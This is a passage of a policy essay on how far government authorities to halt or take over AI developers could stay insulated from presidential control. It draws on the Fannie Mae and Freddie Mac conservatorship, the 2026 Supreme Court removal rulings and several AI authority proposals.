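Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson publicly described the conservatorships as a "time out" (Layton, 2023). On their fifteenth anniversary, Donald Layton, a former chief executive of Freddie Mac, wrote in *The GSE Conservatorships* that nobody in 2008 had expected them to last so long and that he saw no end in sight.

The conservator's legal purpose was to restore the firms to a sound condition, but it had no deadline. Congress did set one for the Treasury's power to buy the firms' stock, which expired at the end of 2009. A week earlier, on 24 December, the Treasury agreed to give the firms as much money as they needed through 2012. Its agreements with the firms stayed in force after the power expired, and officials changed the dividend terms in 2012 without going back to Congress.

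The sweep also blocked one way for the firms to leave government control. Because they gave up their whole surplus every quarter, they could not build the capital they would need to stand alone or save enough to buy back the Treasury's shares. Officials began to reverse this only in 2019, when they let the firms hold larger reserves, and in January 2021 they suspended the dividend until the firms meet set capital levels.

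President Trump said in June 2026 that he was still considering a public share offering (Wolak, 2026, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*). By November the push to privatize the firms had collapsed (Pascus, 2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart*). In October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the administration expected to deal with the firms' ownership "next year or the year after", and that its priority was to keep mortgage rates from rising relative to government bond yields.

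Bessent's priority explains much of the delay. Home buyers are used to the present arrangement, and a badly handled exit could raise their monthly payments. An official who ends the conservatorship takes the blame if that happens, while one who waits leaves the problem to a successor. Regulators made the same calculation when they kept insolvent thrifts open, though in that case they were putting off intervention rather than withdrawal.

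A conservator of an AI developer would probably find it even harder to give up control. To return the company to its owners, an official would have to declare it safe and then answer for any later accident. The company's models might also have become useful to the government. If legislators want the company to return to private control, they have to write the conditions for its release before the takeover, when nobody yet benefits from keeping control.

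### What the courts could decide

The 2008 law also provides that "no court may take any action to restrain or affect" the agency's work as conservator unless the director asks for review or another provision allows it. The FDIC has similar protection when it closes a bank, for good reason. A conservator who had to defend each decision in court could not stop a panic, and a judge who froze a rescue for a month might destroy the firm.

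Shareholders tested the clause at the Supreme Court in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). They argued that a conservator must preserve a company, and that giving away its net worth did the opposite. All nine justices rejected this argument. The statute lets the agency act in the best interests of the firm "or the Agency", and the Court read this to include the interests of the public the agency serves. The FHFA could reasonably have concluded in 2012 that the sweep protected the mortgage market. It was therefore acting as a conservator, so the clause barred the courts from stopping it.

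No legislator voted for the 2012 sweep, which gave the firms' net worth to the Treasury. Nielson (2021), whom the Court had appointed to defend the agency's structure, quotes a remark from oral argument that this amounts to "nationalizing the company".

Other shareholders sued for breach of contract and got further. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them in July 2026 in *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (FindLaw). It held that the clause bars orders that would stop the conservator but not awards of damages. The question also differed from the one in *Collins*, because a step within the agency's powers can still violate what shareholders reasonably expected when they bought their shares. The jury had heard that the FHFA and the Treasury received a report two weeks before the sweep showing that the firms' latest quarterly profit exceeded the 10% dividend,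 and that officials responded with a "renewed push" to adopt the sweep.

The jury awarded $612.4 million, and interest brought the judgment to $812 million. By then the firms had paid $151.2 billion more than they would have under the old formula, almost 200 times the judgment. That ratio overstates the injustice, because shareholders had no certain claim to the money and the judge did not let them seek the dividends they said they had lost. But an official who expects a judgment of about half a cent for each extra dollar collected has little reason to hesitate.

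The shareholders sued in 2013, and the appeals court refused the agency a rehearing in October 2026, fourteen years after the sweep. The shareholders got a ruling, but far too late to influence the conservator. A developer under state control would need a judge to rule while the authority's decision can still be changed.

### From independent director to presidential appointee

In *Collins*, the justices also held, by seven votes to two, that Congress may not stop a president from dismissing an agency's single head. The ruling ended the director's protection and gave the president control of the agency. The shareholders had challenged the agency's independence to get the sweep cancelled. They won the constitutional argument but did not get the sweep cancelled, because the officials involved had held their posts lawfully.

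President Biden's administration replaced the director, Mark Calabria, almost immediately, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Collins et al. v. Yellen, Secretary of the Treasury et al*. Calabria had begun a five-year term in 2019. If the protection from removal had remained, Biden would have had to wait until 2024 to choose a successor, whose term could have lasted into 2029.

The Court also found that the statute had never protected acting directors from dismissal. An acting director had agreed to the sweep, so the most consequential decision of the conservatorship came from someone the president could have removed at will. A law that protects only a confirmed head leaves a president free to keep the post vacant and rely on an acting one.

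Trump's director, Bill Pulte, also chairs the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He has used the office for purposes that have little to do with keeping the firms solvent, such as urging the Justice Department to prosecute officials over alleged errors in their mortgage applications. These officials included the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and Senator Adam Schiff. Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026) reported that almost all the officials were Democrats or Democratic appointees who had clashed with Trump. Prosecutors indicted James, but a judge threw out the case because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful. Congress's auditors said they were investigating whether Pulte had misused his position to access the mortgage records of Trump's opponents.

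These are allegations, and Mother Jones leans left. But whoever controls Fannie Mae controls the financial records of millions of households, whether or not the allegations are true. People's conversations with an AI system are more revealing than a mortgage file, and a conservator with all the powers of a developer's managers could read them unless the statute forbade it.

On 30 September 2026 the agency's watchdog, its inspector general's office, wrote to Congress that its budget for the coming year would be $20 million. The office had asked for $57.6 million, according to a letter from Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), who called the cut unlawful. *Housing finance agency chief moves to slash watchdog’s budget* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the office expected to lose up to 80% of its staff and to stop criminal investigations. Pulte answered that the office cost more, as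 a share of agency spending, than its counterparts. A month later, Reuters reported on a finding that the agency had refused to give the office records for reviews that Congress requires (Taylor and Prentice, 2026, *Trump appointee Bill Pulte’s housing agency obstructed watchdog, report says*).

Congress had given the FHFA its own income so that politicians could not cut off its funding. But the director passes part of that income to the agency's watchdog, which let the director squeeze the watchdog's budget. When the Court struck down the director's protection from removal by the president, the agency kept its independent income. It now answers to the president but doesn't need Congress's money, which is arguably worse than an ordinary department. Legislators could avoid this by stating in the statute that if a court removes the head's protection, the agency's power to take over a company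 also lapses or passes to a body that Congress funds every year.

### Tucker's conditions

Congress may still have been right to delegate the decision, but the takeover raises the question of which decisions unelected officials should make at all. Paul Tucker, who helped to run the Bank of England until 2013, set out an answer in his 2018 book *Unelected Power* and again in lecture slides (Tucker 2023). He accepts that delegation can make a promise credible when nobody would otherwise believe it. Baltensperger (2019), reviewing the book, stressed that Tucker considers this necessary but not sufficient to justify delegation.

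The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) lists five conditions. The table applies them to two rungs of the ladder of escalation.

| Tucker's condition | Halting one model for some weeks | Running an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear goal that outsiders can monitor | Possible, if the law ties the halt to a published rating | Hard, since safety, income and service to users conflict |
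| Settled support for the goal, across parties and over time | Partial: the aim is widely shared, the acceptable cost is not | No |
| A commitment problem | Yes, once customers depend on the model | Yes, both in starting and in stopping |
| Tools that people confidently expect to work | Doubtful if rivals sell a similar model | Untried |
| No large choices about who gains and loses, or about the balance of political power | Mostly met if the halt is short | Not met |

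In his slides, Tucker explains settled preferences by contrasting financial stability with environmental policy, and gives taxes and social security as examples of large distributive choices. AI safety currently looks more like environmental policy than financial stability. Trump has dismissed the gravest fears about AI as a hoax, while legislators from both parties sponsor bills to act on them. An agency that halted models under these conditions would be making the choice that politicians had failed to make.

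Fannie and Freddie show how quickly a conservator starts deciding who gets what. One of the FHFA's two priorities for the firms in 2025 was "equitable access to affordable and sustainable housing", a goal that determines who gets a loan. A conservator of an AI developer would have to decide which customers get scarce computing power, whether to sell software that replaces their employees, and whether the armed forces may use the models. Anthropic lost a defense contract after refusing some military uses. A conservator acting in "the best interests of the Agency" could drop such limits without asking anyone, so control of a powerful technology would be decided without voters' approval.

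In his slides, Tucker distinguishes functions that could meet his conditions for delegation after some repair from those that never could. Delegating the second kind creates an "unremediable legitimacy problem", and he calls keeping it under political control "sensible". The power to order a short halt seems to be the first kind. Congress could debate how much danger is acceptable, write the answer into law as a specific standard, and delegate its application. This would also reduce the damage from a partisan appointment, because in Tucker's view a specific objective limits how far politicians can change policy by choosing who runs the agency. The FHFA's broad mandate set no such limit. Taking over a developer seems like a decision an agency should not make alone.

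### What voters can judge

Economists have reached a similar division by asking what motivates each kind of official. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini assume that politicians want to be re-elected, that bureaucrats want a reputation for competence, and that results depend on effort, ability and luck. They find that a bureaucrat does better when a task is technical, so that ability matters more than effort, or when people are very unsure whether the decision-maker has the ability. For policies that redistribute, the right choice depends on what instructions the bureaucrat can receive, but a politician will not want to delegate those policies in any case.

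Testing whether a model can break into a power grid is technical in this sense, and engineers' concern for their standing among their peers is a reasonable incentive to get it right. The incentive weakens if the tests stay secret, since peers can't judge work they don't see. The claim about politicians' preferences also fits the mortgage case fairly well. Congress put an independent agency in charge of the firms, but the firms could not pay dividends to anyone without the consent of the Treasury, the department closest to the president. A president would likely let an AI agency do the testing but keep control of contracts, export licenses and any government stake.

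Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole examined the case against elections more directly in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004). Elections let voters remove bad officials, but they also tempt good ones to pander by doing what is popular when they know it is wrong. Suppose that after a frightening incident most voters want the government to shut a model down, and that the popular choice in such cases is right 60% of the time. An official who cares only about re-election always shuts the model down, so he is right 60% of the time. An official who never faces voters does what he thinks best. If there is a 70% chance that he shares the public's interests, and he otherwise does the opposite of what they require, he is right 70% of the time and serves the public better than the panderer. If that chance were only 50%, he would serve it worse.

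Maskin and Tirole argue that officials should not face elections when voters know little about the right action, when it is hard to find out, and when the results of a decision take long to appear. All three conditions apply to judging the danger of a new model. Voters have not seen the tests, few people could interpret them, and once an authority stops a model, there is no evidence of what it would have done.

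They do not hold for much else that a takeover involves. People quickly find out whether they have lost their jobs, and they can tell whether a government they distrust is running the service that their doctors and schools use. On these subjects elections give officials good incentives. National security is harder to classify, because voters know little about it but would be badly hurt if the official's interests were not theirs. The case for delegation in the example depends entirely on the 70%, and making an office independent does not raise that figure. It depends on who makes the appointment, who may object, and who can inspect the work afterwards.

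The arguments therefore favor letting an insulated authority judge the danger and order a temporary halt, while elected officials decide on any lasting takeover. But a developer whose models are used in government ministries may reasonably doubt that Congress would approve a takeover, so the threat would deter it less. Letting the authority run a company's essential services for a few weeks, pending a vote, would restore some of that deterrence.

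### Restoring some accountability, and what it costs

Legislators can make a delegated power accountable in several ways. Some of these methods weaken the threat to developers, though not always as much as one would expect.

When the FHFA announced the sweep, it did not have to publish the firms' latest profits alongside its reasons. A jury saw that evidence ten years later. An authority that had to publish its findings with each order would find a bad decision harder to defend and easier to withdraw. But publication would show developers exactly how close to the limit they can go and give lawyers a text to attack. The authority might also favor cases that are easy to explain over more dangerous ones. These drawbacks seem acceptable if the law lets the authority withhold details useful to an attacker, but someone outside it should still read what it withholds. An inspector general whose budget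 the authority's head cannot change is the obvious candidate.

**Fast court review.** A court that can tell sound orders from mistaken ones strengthens a regulator's threat, although cancelling sound orders weakens it. In the earlier worked example, the more often an authority stopped careful developers by mistake, the more often it had to stop racers to deter them. Suppose an authority stops 70% of racers and 60% of careful developers. By the same formula, it would have to stop 73% of racers to deter them, so everyone races. If a court then cancels one in seven of the sound orders and two in three of the mistaken ones, the authority stops 60% of racers and 20% of careful developers. It now has to stop only 47% of racers to deter them, so developers are careful.

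The main question is whether judges can tell them apart. Judges have little experience with AI evaluations, and they tend to defer when the government cites national security. They would also need to rule quickly. The law could keep an emergency halt in force while a court considers it, and require a ruling within, say, 30 days on the evidence the authority had when it acted. A developer that won its case would then lose at most a month, whereas under the clause that protects the FHFA, its owners could lose the company and have only a claim for damages.

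A halt that expires on a set date forces the authority to look at the facts again, but it also gives developers a reason to wait for it to end. If the halt in the worked example expired soon and the developer's loss was only 2 instead of 8, racing would be worth 4 − 6*p*, and the authority would need to act two times in three instead of one time in three. Letting the authority renew the order on fresh findings restores most of the lost deterrence, provided renewal doesn't become automatic. The Treasury's experience in 2009 suggests that the expiry date should apply to the state's control over the company and to every agreement made under it. A date that limits only new purchases gives officials a reason to sign a long contract in the last week.

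Congress could require its own vote to renew a takeover after 60 or 90 days. Had it done so in 2008, members would have had to say in public what they wanted Fannie and Freddie to become. But either default causes problems if members fail to agree. If control lapses without a vote to renew it, a developer needs allies in only one chamber to block renewal, and it may get back a system that is still dangerous. A lapse in 2010 would have returned two firms to their shareholders while they were still drawing on the Treasury, so Congress would almost certainly have renewed, perhaps without much debate. If control continues unless Congress ends it, legislators can avoid the vote and let the takeover drift, as the conservatorship has for 18 years.

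A better rule might let the takeover lapse but keep the halt on the dangerous model in place under the authority's ordinary powers. The owners would get their company back, and the model would stay halted even if Congress deadlocked. Developers would find the threat of a long takeover less credible, but that loss is probably acceptable because long takeovers fit Tucker's conditions poorly.

**Compensation.** Paying every developer the authority stops would weaken the threat. If the state covered half of the developer's loss of 8, racing would be worth 4 − 8*p*, and the chance of a step-in needed to deter racing would rise from a third to a half. Paying only developers stopped by mistake would strengthen the threat. If they were fully compensated, a cautious developer would lose nothing when the authority erred, so the required chance would stay at one third however often that happened.

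Someone then has to decide which developers were careful. An authority that pays compensation out of its own budget will hesitate before every order, so the Treasury should pay, and a court should set the amount. A deadline for payment may matter as much as the amount. A small company may fail while waiting several years for compensation, and the developers that survive a mistaken halt will be the largest ones.

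## The 2026 Supreme Court rulings on independent agencies

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about when the president may dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. By six votes to three, it let him dismiss, for any reason, members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. By five votes to four, it kept a governor of the Federal Reserve in her post. An agency with power over AI developers would be much more like the FTC than the Federal Reserve. Published findings, deadlines and court review only work if the people running an authority take them seriously, and a president who can dismiss those people can replace them with people who don't.

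### Why the president can dismiss FTC commissioners

Congress created the FTC in 1914 and gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms. No more than three could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

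Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same agency and the same statutory wording. In that case, President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies. The justices ruled against Roosevelt because they thought the FTC's work was partly lawmaking and partly judging, and so did not use the president's executive power.

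In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices overruled that decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person. He reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone, so he needs officers to act for him and must be able to dismiss those he no longer trusts. Roberts relied heavily on a debate in the First Congress in 1789, when James Madison argued that the Constitution itself gave the president the power of dismissal and that Congress could not reduce it. Madison's side won the debate, and the Court took the same view in 1926, in a case about a postmaster.

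Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, inferred less from this history. In her account, Congress in 1789 debated whether the president could dismiss officers at all, not whether a law could limit his reasons for doing so. The 1926 case concerned a law that required the Senate's consent to a dismissal, and the FTC's statute had no such requirement.

Roberts then found that three powers the FTC has today are all executive. It writes rules with the force of law, enforces them against companies in its own proceedings, and sues companies in federal court. He reasoned that an agency that carries out a law against private parties is using executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Court had been narrowing the 1935 decision for years.

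The FTC kept its powers. In earlier cases of this kind, the Court struck down the protection from dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force, so powers that Congress had given to an independent agency came under the president's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, doubted that Congress would have delegated so much power had it foreseen this. He also said that Congress can delegate a power by simple majority but may need two thirds of both chambers to take it back, because a president who enjoys that power will veto any bill to remove it.

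### Why Lisa Cook kept her post

On 20 August 2025 Bill Pulte, the FHFA's director, posted a letter accusing the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes as her main residence to get better loans. Less than half an hour later, Trump demanded online that she resign. On 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. Cook sued, and a federal judge ordered that she stay in office during the lawsuit. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order.

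In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices ruled against the government. Roberts again wrote the opinion, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from the FTC case. He rejected the government's claim that no court could review what a president counts as cause for removing a Federal Reserve governor. The cause must be substantial, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Judges should ask whether the cause shows that she is unfit for the post or whether the president merely wants someone "more congenial". They can also keep a governor in office while she sues. Otherwise a president could remove her without good reason and keep her out until the case ended.

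Cook won on procedure. Since 1901, the Court had held that an official with a fixed term and protection from dismissal must be told the charges and have a chance to answer before losing the job. Trump had to give Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post telling her to resign provided none of these. The standard is modest, since the exchange can take place entirely on paper.

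Roberts also explained why Congress may protect these officials when it may not protect FTC commissioners. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. Congress realized, Roberts wrote, that it would have to "tie its own hands", so it created a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, and the Second, chartered in 1816, followed the same model, and the president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politicians' control. The majority accepted this commitment device as constitutional only because the founders had used it for money.

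### The tension between the two rulings

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in the FTC case and dissented in Cook's. She found the rulings in "serious tension" because one sets a rule for every agency that enforces a law against private parties, while the other exempts the Federal Reserve, which does this when it supervises banks. She asked how history could support both the rule and the exception. She also asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers are related closely enough to monetary policy, and whether other agencies might have a history that would exempt them. The government had not challenged the governors' protection from removal, so neither side had argued the point, and she thought the Court should not have decided it.

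Kavanaugh answered that silence would have been dangerous because, after the FTC ruling, people would have wondered whether the president could dismiss several Federal Reserve governors at once, and that doubt alone might have shaken the economy. But he thought the history of independent central banking mattered most. Supporters of an independent AI authority could make a similar argument about the danger of political control, but they have no historical precedent like the national bank founded in 1791.

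The exception is also less secure than it sounds. Roberts declined to define cause fully, which leaves room for Trump to try again, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* pointed out. The opinion confirms that Trump may do so if he gives Cook notice and a hearing, after which the courts could review his reasons. Nobody had yet established the facts about Cook's mortgages, and the Supreme Court did not have the documents. According to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*, there was no sign at the time of the ruling that the criminal investigation Pulte had requested was moving forward. Cook remained a governor while her lawsuit returned to the lower courts.

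Other officials had no such exception. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Trump had also dismissed Democratic members of agencies that protect workers from discrimination and consumers from unsafe products. The FTC ruling greatly weakened any challenge to those dismissals. By then the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans. Its statute still allowed no more than three members from one party, but a president can get around that limit by dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty.

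### What the rulings mean for an AI agency

An authority that inspected models, blocked releases or ordered a developer to halt training would be enforcing the law against private parties, so the President could probably dismiss its head at will. Before June 2026, legislators could hope to avoid this by putting a commission in charge instead of one director. Chief Justice Roberts suggested this remedy in 2020, when the Court struck down the removal protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director. In June 2026 the Court ended the same protection for the FTC, which is a commission, so the remedy no longer works.

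The rule applies to an agency acting as conservator too. In *Collins v. Yellen*, the case about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Court rejected the argument that an agency running a company is only standing in for its private owners. The agency is still doing executive work, because it has to interpret and apply the statute that gave it control.

Dismissing the authority's head is a more powerful override than cancelling a single order, because the successor will probably do what the president wants in later cases too. In the earlier worked example, the official gained 4 by cancelling an order against a racing developer. If he would lose 10 from the bad headlines and Senate fight over a dismissal, he won't dismiss the head over one order. If he expects three such orders, dismissal gains him 12, which outweighs the 10. So the head of an authority that acts often is more exposed to dismissal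 than the head of one that rarely acts. The official may not need to dismiss anyone, since the head can make the same calculation, as Turkey's central bankers could.

Congress might still discourage dismissals by requiring the president to publish his reasons and wait some weeks before a dismissal takes effect. Such a law would limit how he dismisses someone rather than why, so it has a better chance in court. A president could argue, though, that even a short wait forces him to work with someone he doesn't trust.

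The FDIC's statute gives its appointed directors six-year terms but does not specify the grounds on which a president may dismiss them. Roberts explained in Cook's case that a fixed term without protection from dismissal sets only the longest time an official can serve. The directors' independence has therefore rested on custom, and the FTC ruling removes the best argument for reading protection from dismissal into the statute. The FDIC also dates from 1933 and did not inherit the early national banks' role in monetary policy.

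The rulings weaken the rule that two agencies must agree before a failing bank can stay open, since the president can now pressure the heads of both. The rule keeps more of its force where the Federal Reserve supervises the bank, because the president cannot dismiss the officials of one of the two agencies at will. The exception used for Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 also keeps more of its force, because it needs the votes of two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board. The capital thresholds matter more now, because Congress wrote them into law and a president cannot change them by replacing the officials who apply them.

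**The Nuclear Regulatory Commission** is the closest existing model for an AI licensing agency, because it decides who may run a reactor and can order one to shut down. The law protects its five commissioners from dismissal in almost the same words that protected the FTC's. The ruling did not formally strike down that protection, but Sotomayor listed the commission among those likely to come under full presidential control, and it is hard to see how its work differs from the FTC's for this purpose. Trump had already dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A "nuclear regulator for AI" would now have leaders whom the president could dismiss at will.

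### The case for a head whom the president can dismiss

Roberts and the other justices in the majority believe the power of dismissal creates accountability, because officers answer to the president and the president answers to voters. If power lies with officials whom nobody can dismiss, they argue, people cannot tell whom to blame when something goes wrong. Smith (2026), in the conservative Daily Signal article *Trump v. Slaughter*, stressed that the ruling gives this power to presidents of any party.

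Roberts also denied that independent agencies are free of politics, arguing that agencies cut off from the president tend to depend more on Congress. He quoted a 2001 article that made much the same point, written by Justice Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, when she was a law professor. The thrift crisis supports him here, because the regulator that five senators pressed over Lincoln Savings was formally independent of the president.

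The argument has some force for AI. A president who can blame an independent authority may care less about a disaster than one who knows voters will blame him. In the worked example, if sole responsibility raised the official's figure for the harm from 6 to 11, above the cost of 10, he would step in himself, and nobody would need an insulated agency.

Voters can hold a president accountable only if they see the harm in time and can trace it to a decision. A catastrophe may come years after the president who failed to prevent it has left office, and a president in his second term will not face voters again. Voters also knew little about the decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. The majority's reasoning is stronger for visible mistakes, such as an unnecessary shutdown of a popular service, than for the catastrophes a step-in authority exists to prevent.

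Sotomayor argued that the Constitution values stability and impartial treatment as well as accountability. A president could already influence the FTC by choosing its chair, shaping its budget and dismissing a commissioner who neglected the job, and the agency's priorities changed from one administration to the next.

Gorsuch worried about the president's combined powers. A business that has displeased the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but the president can now coordinate several agencies against it. Gorsuch wants courts to limit how much lawmaking and judging Congress can hand to agencies. An AI statute that told an agency to stop "unsafe" models without defining the word would invite a challenge that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. The possibility of coordinated pressure also makes an assurance from one AI agency less valuable to developers, since a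 careful company could still face trouble from other agencies.

### Giving the power to the Federal Reserve

Congress might be tempted to make the Federal Reserve the AI authority because its governors are still protected and it sets its own budget. On paper, no other federal body could make a more believable threat to step in.

In a footnote, Roberts wrote that upholding the Federal Reserve's present powers does not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Halting a training run has little to do with monetary policy, so a developer that received such an order from the Fed would sue immediately and have a good chance of winning.

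The attempt could also damage the bank, because a president who wanted control of AI policy would have a new reason to attack it. The bank's protection survived by one vote, although only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that it was unconstitutional.

A smaller role for the Federal Reserve looks safer. It already supervises many banks, and it could require them to keep a backup for any AI model they depend on, or to stop using one that put their business at risk. That would make withdrawing a model less disruptive, at least in finance, but it would not stop a developer from training or selling one.

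### A body that only tests and reports

Roberts left room for Congress to create independent agencies that help with its own work, such as investigating and reporting, as long as they use no executive power. Congress could set up a testing office modeled on GAO, its auditor, whose head the president cannot dismiss. The office would test models and publish ratings, so the public would know if a president ignored a bad one.

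The rating could not take a model off the market by itself. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law that required the president to make spending cuts that GAO's head had determined. It held that an official whom Congress can dismiss may not carry out the laws. An automatic ban based on the office's rating would be unconstitutional for the same reason. The office would also need access to unreleased models. If a developer refused, Congress would have to rely on its own subpoenas or on a Justice Department that the president controls.

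Inside an ordinary agency, Congress might protect the engineers and scientists below the head from dismissal. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court voted 7–1 to let Congress protect a special prosecutor who investigated senior officials, and it has long allowed some limits on dismissing lower-ranking officers. It is unclear how much of this survives. *A President Unbound*, in the California Law Review, contrasts *Morrison* with the new decision and argues that the Court effectively overruled more than *Humphrey's Executor*. Presidents can also weaken staff protection without going to court. Gorsuch noted a 2026 rule that makes it easier to dismiss people in tens of thousands more government posts.

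### Asking a judge first

Congress could require a judge's approval for each step-in, much as the police need a warrant to search a house. Federal judges serve for life, and a president cannot dismiss them. This would protect careful developers well, because officials who wanted to halt a company's model over a refused defense contract would still have to persuade a judge that the model met the trigger. In an emergency, a judge could hear only the government's side and rule within hours, then hold a full hearing a few days later.

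Judges can prevent unjustified interventions, but involving them would add almost nothing to the threat that reckless developers face, because a judge can rule only when someone asks. The Supreme Court treats the choice to go to court as a core executive power that Congress may not separate from the presidency, so the official who files the request serves at the president's pleasure. Suppose the president lets the official ask in only one case in five. Even if the judge approves every request, a racing developer faces a 20% chance of intervention, well below the one third that would make it careful in the worked example.

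Congress could let others, such as rival developers or hospitals that use a model, ask a court to step in. They would have to show that the model had injured them or was about to, which is hard when the danger is a catastrophe that has not happened. Some federal judges also question laws that let private people enforce public rules, and the FTC ruling gives those judges new arguments.

### Step-in rights in a contract

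Lenders to large construction projects often have a contractual right to take over the work if the builder defaults. The government could ask for a similar right when it buys AI services, leases federal land for a data center or supplies cheap computing power. The developer would agree in advance to suspend the model or hand over its operation if independent testers found a specified danger. A court would then be enforcing the developer's own promise, so the developer would find it harder to argue that officials had acted without legal authority.

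Contracts can also bind the government. During the thrift crisis, regulators promised some healthy thrifts that they could count goodwill as capital if they took over failing ones, but in 1989 Congress largely ended the practice. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Congress could still change the rule, but the government had to pay for the breach. That is a real override cost, though taxpayers bear it rather than the officials responsible. Payment can also be slow, as the Fannie Mae shareholders' long wait for their judgment shows.

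If the government holds the step-in right, the president can decline to use it. He could not control a private holder, such as an insurer or a group of hospitals, and it would use no executive power. But a private holder would guard against its own losses, not the public's. It could also accept payment to give up the right, because the parties to a contract can always agree to change it. If a developer stood to gain 4 by racing and the insurer expected to lose only 1, both would be better off if the developer paid the insurer 2 not to step in. McCallum's objection to contracts with central bankers applies here too. A developer that intended to race could also refuse to sign, unless it badly needed what the government was offering.

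### State agencies

The FTC ruling concerns the federal executive, so a president still cannot dismiss a state regulator. States may also protect their officials from their own governors if their constitutions allow it. Roberts noted that governors in most of the early states could act only with a council's consent, though he did so to explain why the framers rejected that model. State officials have closed large firms before, including Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank.

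A state that can only ban sales to its own residents would have little effect on a developer. Suppose a quarter of a developer's customers live in the state and the state is certain to act. In the worked example, the developer would keep three quarters of its gain of 4 and suffer a quarter of the loss of 8, so it would still gain 3 − 2 = 1 by racing. States with more than a third of its customers would have to act together to make racing a net loss. California is in a stronger position because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there, so it might be able to regulate the companies themselves as well as their sales. But a developer can move its training elsewhere, and a state that depends on the industry for taxes and jobs has reasons to wait.

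Congress can also override state law by passing a federal one. Republicans hold both chambers until January 2027, but most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so they need Democratic support to do this. After that, Democrats will control Congress and Trump will still have his veto. State regulators therefore have some protection for now. But some decisions depend on secret intelligence that state regulators would lack, and a federal government that disliked a state's decision could refuse to share it.

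### An agency with its own income

A levy on developers would free an AI authority from annual spending votes. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in 2024, when it upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve's earnings. The levy would stop a hostile Congress from underfunding the authority and would let the authority pay engineers well enough to keep them. It would also deprive the White House of the yearly budget process, which Sotomayor listed among the ways a president influences agencies.

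Independent funding does not protect the authority's head from dismissal, however, so the authority could end up like the FHFA, answering to the president without needing money from Congress. Congress would then lose what Gorsuch counted as its most notable remaining tool for influencing how a president uses delegated powers. A dedicated fund makes more sense for costs that politicians might be tempted to cut, such as moving hospitals off a withdrawn model or paying the authority's inspector general. Congress could then vote on the rest of the budget each year, and refuse to fund the authority if a president was using it against developers he disliked.

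## Proposals for an AI authority in 2026

After the June rulings, the president would be free to fire nearly any federal official who had power over AI developers. Most proposals in Washington leave that control in place and let a cabinet secretary step in. A few are meant to limit it, either by asking the president for a promise or by putting a private body in charge. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

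Some of the proposals come from outside Congress. *The AI Regulatory Commission*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2026), calls for a five-member agency. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, by the lawyer Thomas (2026), proposes a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have backed similar bodies. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, by the law professor Gadinis (2026), would rely on independent auditors instead.

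| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Protection from dismissal | Main route of override | Strongest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | None | President instructs or replaces the Secretary | Halt to training or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Serious incident outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary | None | Same | Shutdown of a system |
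| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI without approval, or any superintelligence | Secretary of a new AI department | None | Same, or the Secretary redefines "advanced" | Dissolving the company |
| Sunstein's commission | Imminent or catastrophic threat | Five commissioners | A presidential promise that no court can enforce | President breaks the promise | Emergency order of unstated reach |
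| Thomas's private regulator | Failed tests or broken rules | Private board; federal supervisor in major cases | Board members only | Supervisor reverses the board on appeal | Suspending a released model |
| Google's standards body | Tests before release | Industry-funded body under federal supervision | Not settled | Not settled | Blocking a release |
| Gadinis's auditors | None | Private auditors | Outside the president's reach | Regulators veto new standard-setters | Inspection |

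### Emergency orders from a cabinet secretary

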